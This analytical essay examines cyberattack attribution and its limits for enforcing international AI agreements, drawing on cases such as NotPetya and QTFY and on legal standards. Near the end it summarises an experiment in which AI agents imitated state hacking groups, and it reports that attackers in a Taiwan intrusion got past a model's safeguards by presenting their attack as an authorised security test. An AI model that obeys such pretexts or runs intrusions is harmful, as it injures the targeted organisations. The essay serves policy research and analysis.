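Governments can also draw on one another's access. The closest arrangement is the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Allies exchange malware samples and server addresses fairly freely, because they lose little by sharing them. They are more careful with finished assessments, and most careful with raw intercepts or anything that could identify a source. The recipient normally needs the supplier's permission to pass any of it on.

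A joint accusation usually begins with one government that has done most of the investigating. It sends its allies a draft and enough intelligence to convince them, and their agencies compare that intelligence with what they already have. Ministers then decide whether to sign, publish their own statement or merely express support. A text that everyone signs tends to include only claims that the most cautious government will accept.

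The signatories of an attribution therefore may not each have investigated the attack. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Boravia carried out an attack. Astria's agency would blame Boravia 90% of the time if Boravia were guilty and 10% of the time if it were innocent. A finding against Boravia then has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 90%. If four equally good allied agencies each investigated from scratch, with different evidence, and all agreed, the combined ratio would be 9⁵, or 59,049, which would leave practically no doubt.

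Now suppose an ally only reads Astria's file. It would sign 95% of the time if Astria were right and 60% of the time if Astria were wrong, because a reader catches some mistakes but misses most. The ally's signature has a ratio of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and raises the probability that Astria is right from 90% to about 93%. Another ally reading the same file would probably add even less, because it would tend to miss the same mistakes.

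Sharing intelligence also makes leaks more likely. After the attack on the State Department, American officials told the press about help from a Western ally, which reportedly annoyed the Dutch. If the Russians had then checked their cameras, everyone who relied on the AIVD's access would have lost it. A small ally may also sign an accusation mainly to keep receiving intelligence, in which case its signature is hardly evidence that the accusation is true.

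### NotPetya

NotPetya, Sandworm's destructive malware, spread in June 2017 from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. The White House assessed the damage at more than $10 billion. On 15 February 2018, Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military. The other Five Eyes members, Denmark and several more countries made or supported the accusation at about the same time.

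The Five Eyes governments did not all make the same claim. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible. Australia blamed actors sponsored by the Russian state, on the advice of its own agencies and after consulting the Americans and the British. Canada referred to actors in Russia, and New Zealand's signals intelligence agency supported its partners' finding. These statements are compatible with five separate investigations, but also with only two whose findings the other governments reviewed, although newspaper readers could easily have counted five verdicts.

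*The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (Eichensehr 2020) argues that international law should require accusers to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check their claims. Such a rule would have helped with the February statements, which contained almost no evidence.

Even so, the accusation over NotPetya has held up well. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of GRU Unit 74455 over NotPetya and other attacks, including one on the 2018 Winter Olympics whose malware contained false clues. Diplomacy may also account for part of the delay in making the accusation. The Washington Post reported that the CIA had concluded with high confidence by November 2017 that the GRU was responsible, about three months before the governments accused it publicly.

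### The QScan and QTRouter seizure

On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department (2026) announced that it and the FBI had seized the domains behind two hacking platforms. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable machines and could break into them. QTRouter hid where traffic came from by sending it through commercial proxy services and hijacked devices such as home routers. The department alleged that a state-sponsored group called QTFY had created and run both platforms, and that the group worked for a Chinese company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology. It listed NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and itself among the victims.

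More detail appeared the same day in *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, the NSA and the CNMF, which is a unit of the American military's Cyber Command. The company dates from 2018, some of its hackers once served in the Chinese military, and it had business relationships with two units of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. QScan handled more than two million tasks on a single day in 2024. In May of that year the hackers took data from over 300 organisations.

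*US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that the government's affidavit described the ministry and the Chinese military as the tools' main users. The FBI also said that QTFY had customers outside the Chinese government but did not identify them. As with Viktor's firm, proof that the company ran QScan doesn't establish which client, if any, ordered a particular break-in. The hackers also bought and sold access to victims' networks on a freelance market, so they may have carried out some intrusions before they had a buyer.

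The advisory contains one good clue about the clients. Programs that connect to a server usually send a line of text identifying the software. Investigators inferred from such lines, sent from addresses in China, that government staff in Jiangsu, Qingdao, Jilin and Sichuan had used QTRouter. This is solid evidence that the state was a customer, but weaker evidence that it ordered any given attack. The advisory's timeline of attacks gives dates and targets but no clients.

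The hackers were not especially careful. They used a Gmail address that contained the group's own name, and in August 2020 someone wrote to it to complain about an attack on a healthcare organisation: "Attacking healthcare in a pandemic is just wrong." The FBI may have obtained the mailbox from Google through a court order, or the complainant may have supplied the message. The group had also hard-coded the domains into both platforms, so neither platform worked after the FBI took the domains.

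The Justice Department's list of victims includes the Senate, but according to the advisory, the hackers scanned its network in March 2026 and failed to get in. No court has tested the allegations at trial. A judge approved the seizures, but a judge can normally do that on probable cause after hearing only the government's side.

Still, American investigators named the company, its tools and some of its clients, and they have done this more than once. On 8 October the Justice Department (2026) announced the seizure of two more tools, Microscan and FishHub. It alleged that hackers working for another Chinese contractor, Integrity Technology Group, had operated them. This was the department's second action against that company's operations in two years.

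### Late answers and missing failures

Greig reports that the FBI had been investigating QTFY's infrastructure since 2018 and had traced a 2019 attack on NASA to places and email addresses in China. The first attack in the advisory's timeline took place in May 2018, more than eight years before the seizure. The FBI may have known who was responsible for most of that time and preferred to keep watching, but outsiders can't distinguish that from a slow investigation.

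Other Chinese networks of hijacked devices also lasted for years. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, notes that one was active for nearly two years before the United States disrupted it in December 2023, and that another ran for more than four years. After the 2023 disruption, a sister network more than doubled in size. Correct attribution evidently did not deter the people who ran these networks.

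An eight-year delay would be too long for most AI agreements. If Boravia stole the files of Astria's best model, Astria could not prove it until long after the model was obsolete. Lindsay's defenders can reply that attributing the Sony attack took less than a month, and that investigators would treat the theft of a leading AI model as an emergency.

The reply works only once somebody notices the theft. Lindsay's argument is more convincing for destruction than for espionage, because a blackout is obvious, whereas spies try to keep their thefts hidden. In the SolarWinds operation, Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, hid malicious code in updates to a widely used network management program. Customers began installing the updates in March 2020, but a security company didn't discover the intrusion until December. The United States formally blamed the SVR four months later. In a longer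 version of his paper, published by the Hoover Institution, Lin writes that investigations are much harder when people notice the clues long after the event.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Other attackers soon used them, including the makers of NotPetya. Few thefts can have mattered more to the agency, but the American government has never publicly said who was responsible. It may know and be keeping quiet for a reason such as protecting a source. If it doesn't know, the most capable state in the world failed to attribute a major theft from its own intelligence service.

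Governments rarely announce that they failed to attribute an attack, so the public record makes them look better at attribution than they are. If governments investigated 100 serious attacks and published 20 successful attributions, the public would see the same 20 whether they had solved 90 or 30. Egloff and Smeets may well be right that attribution has improved, but we can't tell from a growing list of named culprits how often investigators fail. Measuring that would require a list of every serious incident, including the unsolved ones, and no intelligence service has published one.

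Even a good investigator can lean towards blaming the country that attacks most often. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who gets only uncertain evidence about who attacked. Suppose Boravia carries out eight attacks on Astria each year and a third country, Doria, carries out two. When the evidence fits both equally well, the chance that Doria did it is 20%. If Boravia doubles its attacks to sixteen, that chance falls to 11%. Doria then runs less risk of punishment and has more reason to attack. In the model, a defender can also weaken deterrence by seeking too much certainty, so Astria can't solve the problem just by waiting for better proof.

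The view also applies only to capable states, and there aren't many of them. Most governments could not get footage from a camera outside Cozy Bear's office or a warrant for a thousand email accounts. If such a government joined an AI agreement, it would often have to rely on Washington or Beijing to tell it who had broken the rules. It might never see the evidence, because states often withhold anything that would reveal a secret capability (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022, *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution*).

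## The view that public attribution is a political act

A government that relies on the United States or China to tell it who broke the rules also has to consider what that country wants it to believe. Accusers usually name their adversaries and withhold most of the evidence, so even a correct attribution may convince only people who already trusted the accuser. Egloff (2019) points out in *Contested Public Attributions of Cyber Incidents and the Role of Academia* that publicising what other political actors want to keep secret is a political act.

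Suppose an official in a neutral country thinks there is an even chance that Boravia carried out an attack, and Astria then accuses it. The official believes Astria would make this accusation 60% of the time if Boravia were guilty and 3% of the time if it were innocent. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the official should become about 95% sure that Boravia did it. But if the official suspects that Astria accuses its rivals whenever it suits Astria, and would accuse an innocent Boravia 30% of the time, the ratio is only 2 and the probability rises to just 67%. Astria's secret evidence may be equally good in both cases, but the official can't see it and has to judge how trustworthy Astria's accusations are.

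### Why governments name a culprit

Egloff and Smeets advise governments to decide what they want from public attribution before anyone attacks them, because an announcement can achieve one aim and fail at another. A government might want to establish a rule, deter further attacks, disrupt the attackers' work, warn possible victims, bring allies together, or show its own public that the intelligence services are worth their funding.

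Jon Bateman writes that American officials nearly always mention deterrence when they discuss public attribution. His chapter on American policy appears in a volume edited by Levite and colleagues, a joint project of an American and a Chinese think tank. Most American experts doubt that embarrassment alone will change a government's policy, because the government values spying more than it minds bad publicity. An individual hacker may have more to lose, such as the chance to travel abroad or later work for a respectable security company, though some hackers are proud to be named.

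Researchers at Columbia University, whom Egloff and Smeets cite, studied public disclosures about nine hacking groups and found that operations paused for a while, but that the disclosures did not deter similar operations later. Defenders of public attribution prefer to cite the agreement of September 2015, in which Xi Jinping and President Barack Obama promised not to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Many American analysts credit the agreement to public accusations, indictments and threatened sanctions. American officials and security companies then saw less Chinese spying on American targets, but the spying eventually returned to its earlier level.

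Warnings probably work better. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said in 2020 that network administrators fix a flaw faster when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is using it. Such a warning can work even if it names the wrong service, because the flaw needs fixing either way.

Some accusations are mainly for voters or for the victims. In 2016 American prosecutors indicted Iranian hackers for flooding the websites of American banks with traffic. Bateman cites two scholars who say the indictment happened largely because the banks wanted the government to act publicly. An accusation can also draw attention away from the victim's own poor security. Some accusations have to be public because American law requires the government to name the people it prosecutes or sanctions.

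### Why governments often say nothing

For Egloff and Smeets, the decision to publish depends on the government's aim, how good its intelligence is, what it would lose by publishing that intelligence, how serious the incident was, its relations with the accused, and what it can do next. They apply these considerations to a Dutch case.

In April 2018 Dutch counter-intelligence officers, helped by a British tip, caught four GRU officers near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, in a car containing equipment for breaking into the organisation's network. The Dutch expelled the men and said nothing in public for nearly six months. At a press conference in October, they showed the men's passports, photographs of the equipment and a receipt for a taxi from a GRU barracks to a Moscow airport.

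The Dutch gave up almost nothing by publishing, because they had caught the men in person and had no secret source to protect. Nobody leaked the story, so they could choose the moment and coordinate with their allies. Egloff and Smeets think that such a display would have been much harder if the Dutch had learned of the plan by hacking the GRU's computers. They also consider it a poor case for establishing a rule against spying on international organisations, since the NSA had itself got deep into the United Nations' networks, and think it made more sense as a blow against the GRU.

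Most governments have less evidence to show and more to lose by publishing it. Bateman lists a dozen reasons not to attribute an operation publicly. Publication may reveal a source, or show the attackers which mistake gave them away. It may lead the public to demand a stronger response than the government can deliver. The accused state may retaliate, or walk out of talks on something more important. In the same volume, Ariel Levite and June Lee add that once a government has blamed a foreign state, insurers may call the damage an act of war and refuse to pay for it. Insurers did refuse to pay the drug company Merck after NotPetya, though courts in New Jersey sided with Merck.

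A government can also say that a state was responsible without saying which one. Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, did this in June 2020, and most of the press quickly assumed that he meant China. Withholding the name leaves room for private diplomacy, but it gives the unnamed country nothing definite to answer. If the government says nothing at all, other states may conclude that it accepts such attacks.

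### The Chinese objections

The volume that Levite and colleagues edited in 2022 includes chapters by three Chinese scholars, whose objections differ. Fan Yang, a lawyer at Xiamen University, objects to accusations made without adequate evidence or a clear legal argument, not to public attribution as such. Yang argues that these accusations don't deter anyone because they are easy to make. They also inflame opinion in the accusing country, which leaves its government with fewer options, and a country that is always the accused will grow resentful. Yang would require a confidential, time-limited consultation before any public accusation.

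Xu Manshu, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, thinks that blaming a country is mostly useless even when the evidence is good. In Xu's view, attacks continue because software has so many vulnerabilities, and the victim would do better to fix them. Xu accepts that a joint accusation may be more credible, but thinks the public is still hard to persuade because the process behind it is confidential. Xu credits the 2015 agreement to direct talks between Xi and Obama. But the effect of the talks is hard to separate from the effect of pressure, since the indictment of Chinese officers and the threat of sanctions helped make the talks urgent.

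Lu Chuanying, at the same institute, objects most to selective naming. The United States has better intelligence than its rivals and can get records from internet companies on its own territory, so it can make accusations that the accused cannot easily check. It also condemns spying that it does itself. Bateman gives the example of James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, who in 2015 called China the leading suspect in the theft of millions of American personnel records but added that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". Clapper said the Americans would not have hesitated either, given the chance. Lu also complains that the United States prosecutes foreign intelligence officers under its own criminal law for spying that international law does not clearly forbid.

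Selective naming can mislead even when every accusation is correct. If Astria publishes every Boravian intrusion and none by its allies, anyone who counts the accusations will overestimate Boravia's share of intrusions. A footnote to Yang's chapter reports that the five countries that used public attribution most from 2015 to 2020 were the members of the Five Eyes. Their accusations are probably a better guide to what Russia and China have done than to what states in general do.

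The American reply is that Chinese officials control their networks well enough to know whether the accusations are true, whatever the Chinese public believes, and that no country would reveal its best sources to prove an accusation. Bateman also found no American government attribution that later proved wrong. This is only partly reassuring, because outsiders can rarely disprove an accusation without seeing the evidence. Bateman therefore has to rely on leaks, whistleblowers and private companies to expose dishonesty.

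Bateman does report two partial exceptions, both from the 2020 election, though neither was a false accusation of hacking. Trump administration officials contradicted intelligence analysts' conclusions by denying that Russia was supporting the president's re-election and by implying that China's public criticism of American policy was meant to harm his chances. Lu cites the American statements about China and the 2020 election as an example of irresponsible accusation, so the American and Chinese authors hold similar views of this episode.

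### China's own accusations

In 2022 Lu wrote that China's government had made no public attributions of its own, apart from condemning the American surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed. Then, that September, Chinese investigators accused the NSA of hacking a university in Xi'an. Rupp (2024) observes in *Striking the Right Balance* that public attribution had become a popular policy in many states, including Russia and China.

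In 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published three reports on Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States says works for the Chinese state and has broken into American infrastructure. According to the center, American agencies made up the Chinese connection, partly to get money from Congress.

In April 2025 the police in Harbin went further, naming three people as NSA agents and offering a reward for information about them. They accused the three of attacking the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games, which the city had hosted in February. Earlier that month the virus centre had counted about 270,000 foreign attacks on the Games' systems and traced 63% of them to American IP addresses. The police gave outsiders little way to check how they had linked the machines to the three people. Bateman had warned in 2022 that American accusations set a precedent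 for other countries to name American operators.

The Ministry of State Security made a more detailed accusation on 19 October 2025. It said the NSA had attacked the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time, and had begun in March 2022 by exploiting a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service. The attackers allegedly used 42 specialised tools. A technical report published at the same time likened one of them to DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking tool. The resemblance is a reasonable clue, but the Shadow Brokers had published DanderSpritz in 2017, so other attackers could have copied it.

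The ministry called its evidence irrefutable but did not publish enough for outsiders to confirm that the NSA was responsible. The accusation may well be true, since the NSA's job includes spying on China, but hardly anyone in Washington would accept it on the ministry's word. Chinese readers have the same reason to doubt an American statement that gives no more proof.

### When a state is legally responsible

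An impartial legal finding would avoid some of this distrust. The rules for making one are in the Articles on State Responsibility, completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments mostly treat them as customary law, which binds states without their signature. The Sino-European group's report for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy explains how they apply to cyber operations. In the case of Viktor's firm and the stolen model files, Boravia's responsibility depends on what its interior ministry did.

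| What the ministry did | Does the theft count as Boravia's act? |
|---|---|
| Its own officers stole the files | Yes, even if they disobeyed orders, as long as they acted in an official capacity |
| It had given the firm a government power by law, such as national cyber defence, and the firm was using that power | Yes, even if the firm exceeded its authority |
| It told the firm to steal the files | Yes |
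| It told the firm to rob a different company, and the firm took these files too | No, because the firm went beyond its instructions |
| It gave the firm money and tools but left the targets to the firm | No |
| It bought the files afterwards | No, unless Boravia's government clearly acknowledged the theft and adopted it as its own |

A state can also be responsible if it directed or controlled the firm without giving an explicit order. Lawyers disagree about how much control this takes. In 1986 the International Court of Justice required "effective control", meaning that the state controls the particular operation from start to finish and could stop it. The tribunal for the wars in the former Yugoslavia later accepted "overall control" for organised armed groups, which requires the state to support the group and help plan or coordinate its activities, but not to run each operation. The Sino-European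 group thinks that overall control may become the rule for cyber operations but isn't yet. Many hacking groups are also too loosely organised for that test to apply.

These rules favour states that hire contractors and don't ask many questions. In the QTFY case, the alleged business relationship with the Ministry of State Security would not by itself make China legally responsible for any of the break-ins. The American inference that government staff used QTRouter themselves is potentially more important. If investigators could tie one of those officials to a particular intrusion, they wouldn't need to prove that the ministry controlled anybody. (All of this assumes a human culprit, and an AI agent that acts without orders fits the rules less well.)

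Astria could instead complain that Boravia failed to stop a harmful operation launched from its territory. Yang accepts this as a separate obligation, but warns against using it to imply that the state itself carried out the attack. The permitted response should also be milder, because failing to stop a theft is less serious than committing one.

Whichever route Astria takes, it must also show that the theft broke an obligation. International law has no clear rule against peacetime spying, so an AI agreement would probably have to provide one.

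### How much proof is enough

No general rule sets how sure a government must be before it accuses another. International courts have used standards ranging from evidence that merely indicates guilt to something close to proof beyond reasonable doubt. The balance of probabilities and "clear and convincing" evidence fall between the two. Many lawyers favour a sliding scale, on which a government needs better evidence for a graver charge or a harsher response. Yang would normally ask for a clear and convincing case, with enough published evidence for others to cross-check it.

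Governments have no legal duty to publish the evidence behind an attribution. CCDCOE's *Attribution*, a page by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, names eleven states that have confirmed this, among them the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Russia holds that states should refrain from public accusations without the necessary technical evidence. In 2015 a United Nations expert group with American and Chinese members agreed that accusations "should be substantiated". Banks notes in *The Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution* that the group didn't say how much evidence that takes. Banks also quotes the State Department's legal adviser in 2016, who held that a state "acts as its own judge of the facts".

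A mistaken attribution can have legal consequences, though. A state that suffers an unlawful cyber operation may take countermeasures, acts that would normally be illegal, to make the culprit stop. If it picks the wrong country, it has broken international law, even if its judgment was reasonable at the time. Banks points out that waiting is also risky, because by the time the victim is sure, the attack may be over and a countermeasure may look like punishment, which the law forbids.

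The Sino-European group agreed that a state whose servers were used in an attack does not have to prove its innocence. It also found that no government that has published its view of the law accepts a duty to disclose evidence. The European team holds that no particular standard of evidence applies outside a court, and that a government that retaliates bears the risk of being wrong. But the Chinese team wants some minimum standard before a state retaliates, although it concedes that nobody may be able to define one. It also warns that secret evidence makes mistaken retaliation more likely.

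The Chinese and European teams also disagreed about whether a public attribution may rest on evidence that the accuser obtained illegally, for instance by hacking computers in the suspect's country. The Chinese team would not allow it. The European team would, provided the attribution is correct and the accuser answers separately for the illegal hacking. Lawyers dispute whether such hacking is always illegal. If it is, the Chinese rule would exclude even evidence as strong as the pictures the Dutch reportedly obtained from the corridor outside Cozy Bear's office. The rule would suit a state that others often spy on, but the European position is open to a real objection, because a government that breaks into a rival's network to gather proof may reasonably be suspected of doing other things there.

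### Whom an accusation has to convince

Defenders of public attribution can accept much of this and still say that attribution works, because most of its uses don't require the accused to agree. Astria can expel Boravian diplomats or stop trading with Viktor's firm once its own cabinet is convinced. These acts are unfriendly but normally lawful, so Astria doesn't need a legal finding either. Its allies can share defences after a private briefing. Banks suggests that an attribution succeeds if it convinces the responsible state and the victim's own citizens that a response is justified.

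This is a good reply for sanctions and defence. It is less convincing for a treaty that Boravia has signed, though it may be stronger than it looks if Boravia's leaders ordered the theft. They would only need to believe that Astria knows, and Astria wouldn't have to prove it to them. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a secret meeting in Geneva the previous December had linked the Volt Typhoon intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took these rather ambiguous remarks as an admission, though China continued to deny involvement in public. Two governments may therefore be able to discuss a violation privately even if they could not settle it in public.

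Private discussion is much less useful if Boravia's leaders are innocent. A contractor may have acted alone, or a third country may have planted the evidence. Boravia would then need Astria's file to find the culprit, and Astria may refuse to share it because Boravia might be lying. Levite's co-editors George Perkovich and Lu propose that the suspected state investigate a private complaint and report back. They admit that Washington is unlikely to give up public accusations without credible assurances that China would act on private ones.

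Secret evidence is a bigger problem when the treaty has many members. Other parties may have to decide whether to impose penalties, and some will depend on Boravia for trade or weapons. An unsupported accusation gives them an excuse to do nothing. It could also give Astria an excuse to leave a treaty it no longer likes.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned American and Soviet missiles of certain ranges, shows the limits of allied support for an accusation. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. NATO endorsed the accusation in December 2018, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. Its allies' support made leaving easier, but Russia kept the missile and the treaty ended.

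International law lets states agree on special rules of responsibility among themselves, so the parties to an AI agreement could write better rules than the general ones. They could decide how much control over a contractor makes a government responsible, how strong the evidence must be, and who gets to see it. (Lu would go further and create a United Nations body for attribution.) But the United States has been reluctant to accept rules that would also restrict its own cyber operations, and China would be negotiating over secret and illegally gathered evidence, which its lawyers and the Europeans disagreed about.

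## The view that AI removes the fingerprints

Attackers now use AI models to write their code and emails, and some let AI agents run most of an intrusion. Investigators may then find little that points to the people responsible. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes three ways investigators lose clues: code from different attackers looks more alike, telltale language disappears, and activity no longer follows a person's working hours.

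AI could hinder investigators in three ways. Different attackers who use the same model may leave the same traces (convergence). The main effect is that a victim such as Astria can't identify the culprit. An attacker may also tell a model to copy another group's published habits (imitation), which can lead the victim to accuse the wrong country. Finally, weaker attackers may gain abilities that once pointed to a state, which gives investigators more suspects.

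### How distinctive the habits were

The worry assumes that groups had recognisable habits before AI. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025), in *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, checked this against the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Only 52 of its 152 groups (34%) had at least one technique that the catalogue linked to no other group. The most common technique, getting a victim to open a malicious file, was listed for 79 groups. Software was more distinctive, and 73% of the groups used a program that no other group in the catalogue used. But in Malpedia, a malware catalogue with 800 groups, the figure was only 24%.

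The three researchers then combined the catalogues and added more techniques from threat reports and the vulnerabilities each group had exploited. Even so, 64% of groups had no behaviour unique to them. A behaviour can also look unique only because nobody has yet reported it in another group.

A group could still be recognisable by how it combines common techniques. *To Change Or To Stick* (2024) compares the techniques that several well-known groups tend to use together and finds little overlap, with about 75% of the combinations unique. But the comparison covers only a selection of groups, and sparse reporting can make a combination look unique when it isn't.

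AI therefore has less to erase than the word "fingerprints" suggests. Catalogued techniques were often weak evidence even when people did all the typing.

### The Synthetic APTs experiment

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had AI agents imitate five known threat groups: APT28 and Sandworm from Russia's GRU, Cozy Bear from Russia's SVR, China's APT41 and North Korea's Lazarus Group. APT stands for advanced persistent threat, the industry's term for a skilled and patient attacker, usually one that works for a state.

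The attacking model was always Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The researchers gave it a description, two or three thousand words long, of one group's aims, style and typical techniques, which they had compiled from the group's ATT&CK entry. The operator's orders for each network were the same whichever group the agent was playing.

An AI defender opposed the attacker in every run and had a 30-minute head start to change passwords and tighten security. In half the runs the defender was also Opus 4.6, and in the other half it was a much smaller model, alias2-mini. One simulated network represented a technology company and had about 20 machines. The other, a military intelligence scenario, represented a healthcare provider and a government agency, and had about 15 machines with much stronger barriers between its parts. Each of the five groups was run once against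 each defender on each network, for a total of 20 runs of about six hours each.

All ten runs on the company network ended in compromise. None of the ten on the military network did, although in one the attacker took over two machines after the defender's session had ended. The layout of the network determined who won, and the choice of group made no difference. On the company network, the damage depended heavily on whether the defender had changed the preset passwords.

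The researchers then checked how many of the techniques they observed appeared in the assigned group's official profile. These are the results for the company network.

| Group the agent played | Machines taken from Opus 4.6 | Machines taken from alias2-mini | Observed techniques in the group's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cozy Bear (APT29) | 3 | 6 | 33 of 41 (80%) |
| APT28 | 6 | 12 | 32 of 45 (71%) |
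| APT41 | 4 | 11 | 27 of 42 (64%) |
| Sandworm (APT44) | 2 | 10 | 25 of 42 (60%) |
| Lazarus Group | 8 | 10 | 21 of 38 (55%) |

The percentages apparently pool each group's two runs, because every total is larger than the number of techniques in any single run. They also measure only the share of the agents' actions that matched the profile. By the researchers' count, the agents used between 4% and 34% of the assigned group's techniques that the networks allowed.

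All five groups began by scanning the network, looking for services on it and guessing passwords. In eight of the ten company runs, the agents also took over Velociraptor, a tool the defenders used to manage their machines, although no group's profile includes this. The groups differed only later in an attack, and almost entirely on the company network.

Balassone and colleagues conclude that individuals can now use AI agents to act like well-known state groups. They think that the agents behave enough like these groups for investigators to confuse the two, and that anyone with access to a model can therefore stage a false flag.

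### Would the imitation fool anyone?

The experiment supports convergence better than it supports imitation. The researchers scored each agent only against its assigned group, and a 55% match with Lazarus means little unless the matches with the other four groups are lower. The paper's lists for the five groups overlap a good deal, and all of them include running commands in PowerShell (a standard Windows tool) and logging in to other machines remotely. Most of the techniques ticked for the Lazarus agent are also on the list for APT28. If that agent matched Lazarus at 55% and APT28 at 60%, an analyst who relied on this measure would blame Russia, and the imitation of North Korea would have failed.

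Nobody tried to attribute the runs blind, either. A fair test would mix the agents' logs with logs from real intrusions by the same groups, then ask analysts who was behind each one. Without such a test, the claim that analysts would be fooled is a guess. The technique labels may also be slightly generous. The same AI model summarised the logs and labelled the techniques, and a human supervisor checked its work. The paper mentions no attempt to hide from either which group the agent was playing.

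The agents also left out much of what makes these groups recognisable. They used no custom malware, did not encrypt their communications with their own servers and did not cover their tracks. The real Cozy Bear is known for staying hidden for months, but in one run the agent playing it set off alarms after about two hours by repeatedly guessing passwords. An experienced analyst would probably have doubted that this was the SVR.

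Even the evidence for convergence has a weakness, because one team ran all 20 attacks with the same model and software, and gave every agent on a network the same orders. An investigator who compared the logs might correctly conclude that a single operator was behind the attacks. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one attacking model and that nearly all their results come from one agent system. An early trial on an independent system gave matches in the same range for APT28 and Cozy Bear. In a better test, unconnected teams would build their own systems and pursue their own aims.

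The two conclusions are also in some tension. Balassone and colleagues describe the agents' traces as "too generic" to tell the groups apart, but a false flag has to point to somebody in particular. They reply that the groups look alike early in an attack and differ later. This is consistent, but it means an agent would have to get deep into a network before its disguise had much effect.

Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the attacking system and alias2-mini, and supplies alias2-mini to governments. The paper declares no competing interests. The company benefits if people believe its agents can attack like a state, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

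The gaps may not last. Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models, and a newer model told to write its own malware and avoid detection might do much better. The researchers plan to test instructions that emphasise stealth.

### Imitation in the Heron case

Code is harder to imitate than a list of techniques, and there is little research on how well models can do it. Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, trained a program to identify which project a piece of Java code came from, with 95% accuracy. They then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrite ten samples, in some cases to match another programmer's style, and tested whether the program could still identify the source. We can't conclude much about today's attackers from ten samples and two models from 2022 and 2023. The test also measured only whether the code escaped recognition, which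 is easier than getting the program to attribute it to someone the attacker wants to frame.

Suppose, though, that imitation works well. In the invented hospital case, investigators were 75% sure that Heron was guilty after allowing for the published report on its methods. They based that figure partly on expecting the shared code in 60% of Heron's intrusions and 10% of other people's, a ratio of 6.

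Now anyone can give the report to a model and ask for code in Heron's style, and the 10% rises to 40%. The ratio falls to 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The servers still add nothing, and the intruders' office hours still have a ratio of 2. From the same starting odds of 1:4, the calculation becomes:

1/4 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.75

That is a probability of about 43%. The investigators have the same clues as before, but Heron is now more likely to be innocent than guilty.

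The result depends heavily on the 40%, and attackers who can imitate Heron may not want to. For the figure to rise from 10% to 40%, the people behind three in ten of the other intrusions would have to start copying Heron. A ransomware gang that wants money has little reason to do that. If the people behind only one in twenty of the other intrusions did, the figure would rise to 15%, the ratio would be 4, and the investigators would still be 67% sure.

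A state that secretly breaks an AI agreement has a much better reason to frame someone else than a gang does, so the higher figure may be more accurate in the cases that matter most for a treaty.

### Two groups that look like one, and one that looks like several

Convergence has already appeared in criminals' code. CSIS cites FunkLocker and RALord, two ransomware programs with the same encryption flaws. The flaws come from templates produced by WormGPT, an AI tool for criminals. An analyst who didn't know this could easily take these unusual shared flaws as a sign that one programmer wrote both programs.

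AI can also make one group look like several. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) discusses a report by the security company Bitdefender on SilkParasite, a group that spies on governments in Central Asia. SilkParasite had built seven families of remote access tools, programs that let an intruder control a machine from afar. It wrote them in several programming languages, gave them different ways of communicating and regularly changed its servers and file names. Leftover test functions and placeholder encryption keys suggested that the group had used AI. Uren expects this approach to make grouping intrusions by behaviour much harder.

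Bitdefender still linked all seven tools. Two of them, one in Go and one in C++, shared a high-level design, and Bitdefender suspects that SilkParasite used AI to help build both from the same specification, though it concedes that the resemblance isn't conclusive. It has only medium confidence that the group is connected to China. The case shows that a careful company can sometimes link tools despite their differences, but nobody knows how many others Bitdefender failed to link.

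If Heron worked like this, investigators might find familiar code in only 20% of its intrusions instead of 60%. When they did find some, the ratio would be 0.2/0.1 = 2, even if nobody was imitating Heron. Combined with the evidence from office hours, that would make them 50% sure. In the other 80% of Heron's intrusions, they would have no code to match.

### The Taiwan intrusion

In early July 2026, AI agents broke into Taiwanese government systems. Over four days, up to eight agents at a time mapped 21 systems, got into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records, according to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* (2026). They also targeted Taiwan's nuclear safety agency, at least seven energy companies and some government suppliers.

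Dream, an Israeli security company, discovered the operation in an online archive of 1,395 files. The attackers had built their system from Hermes and OpenClaw, two free programs that let a language model carry out long tasks. They got past the model's safeguards by presenting the attack as an authorised security test. People still played a large part. Dream found that a system this capable needs careful adjustment and takes more work than simply running a model, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*.

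Dream could not determine which model the attackers used. CyberScoop refers to open-source models, but the parts Dream identified were the agent programs, which can generally work with either an open-weight model or a company's paid service. The difference matters to investigators because the company may have records of its users. If the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines, knowing its name would hardly narrow the search, since anyone can download it.

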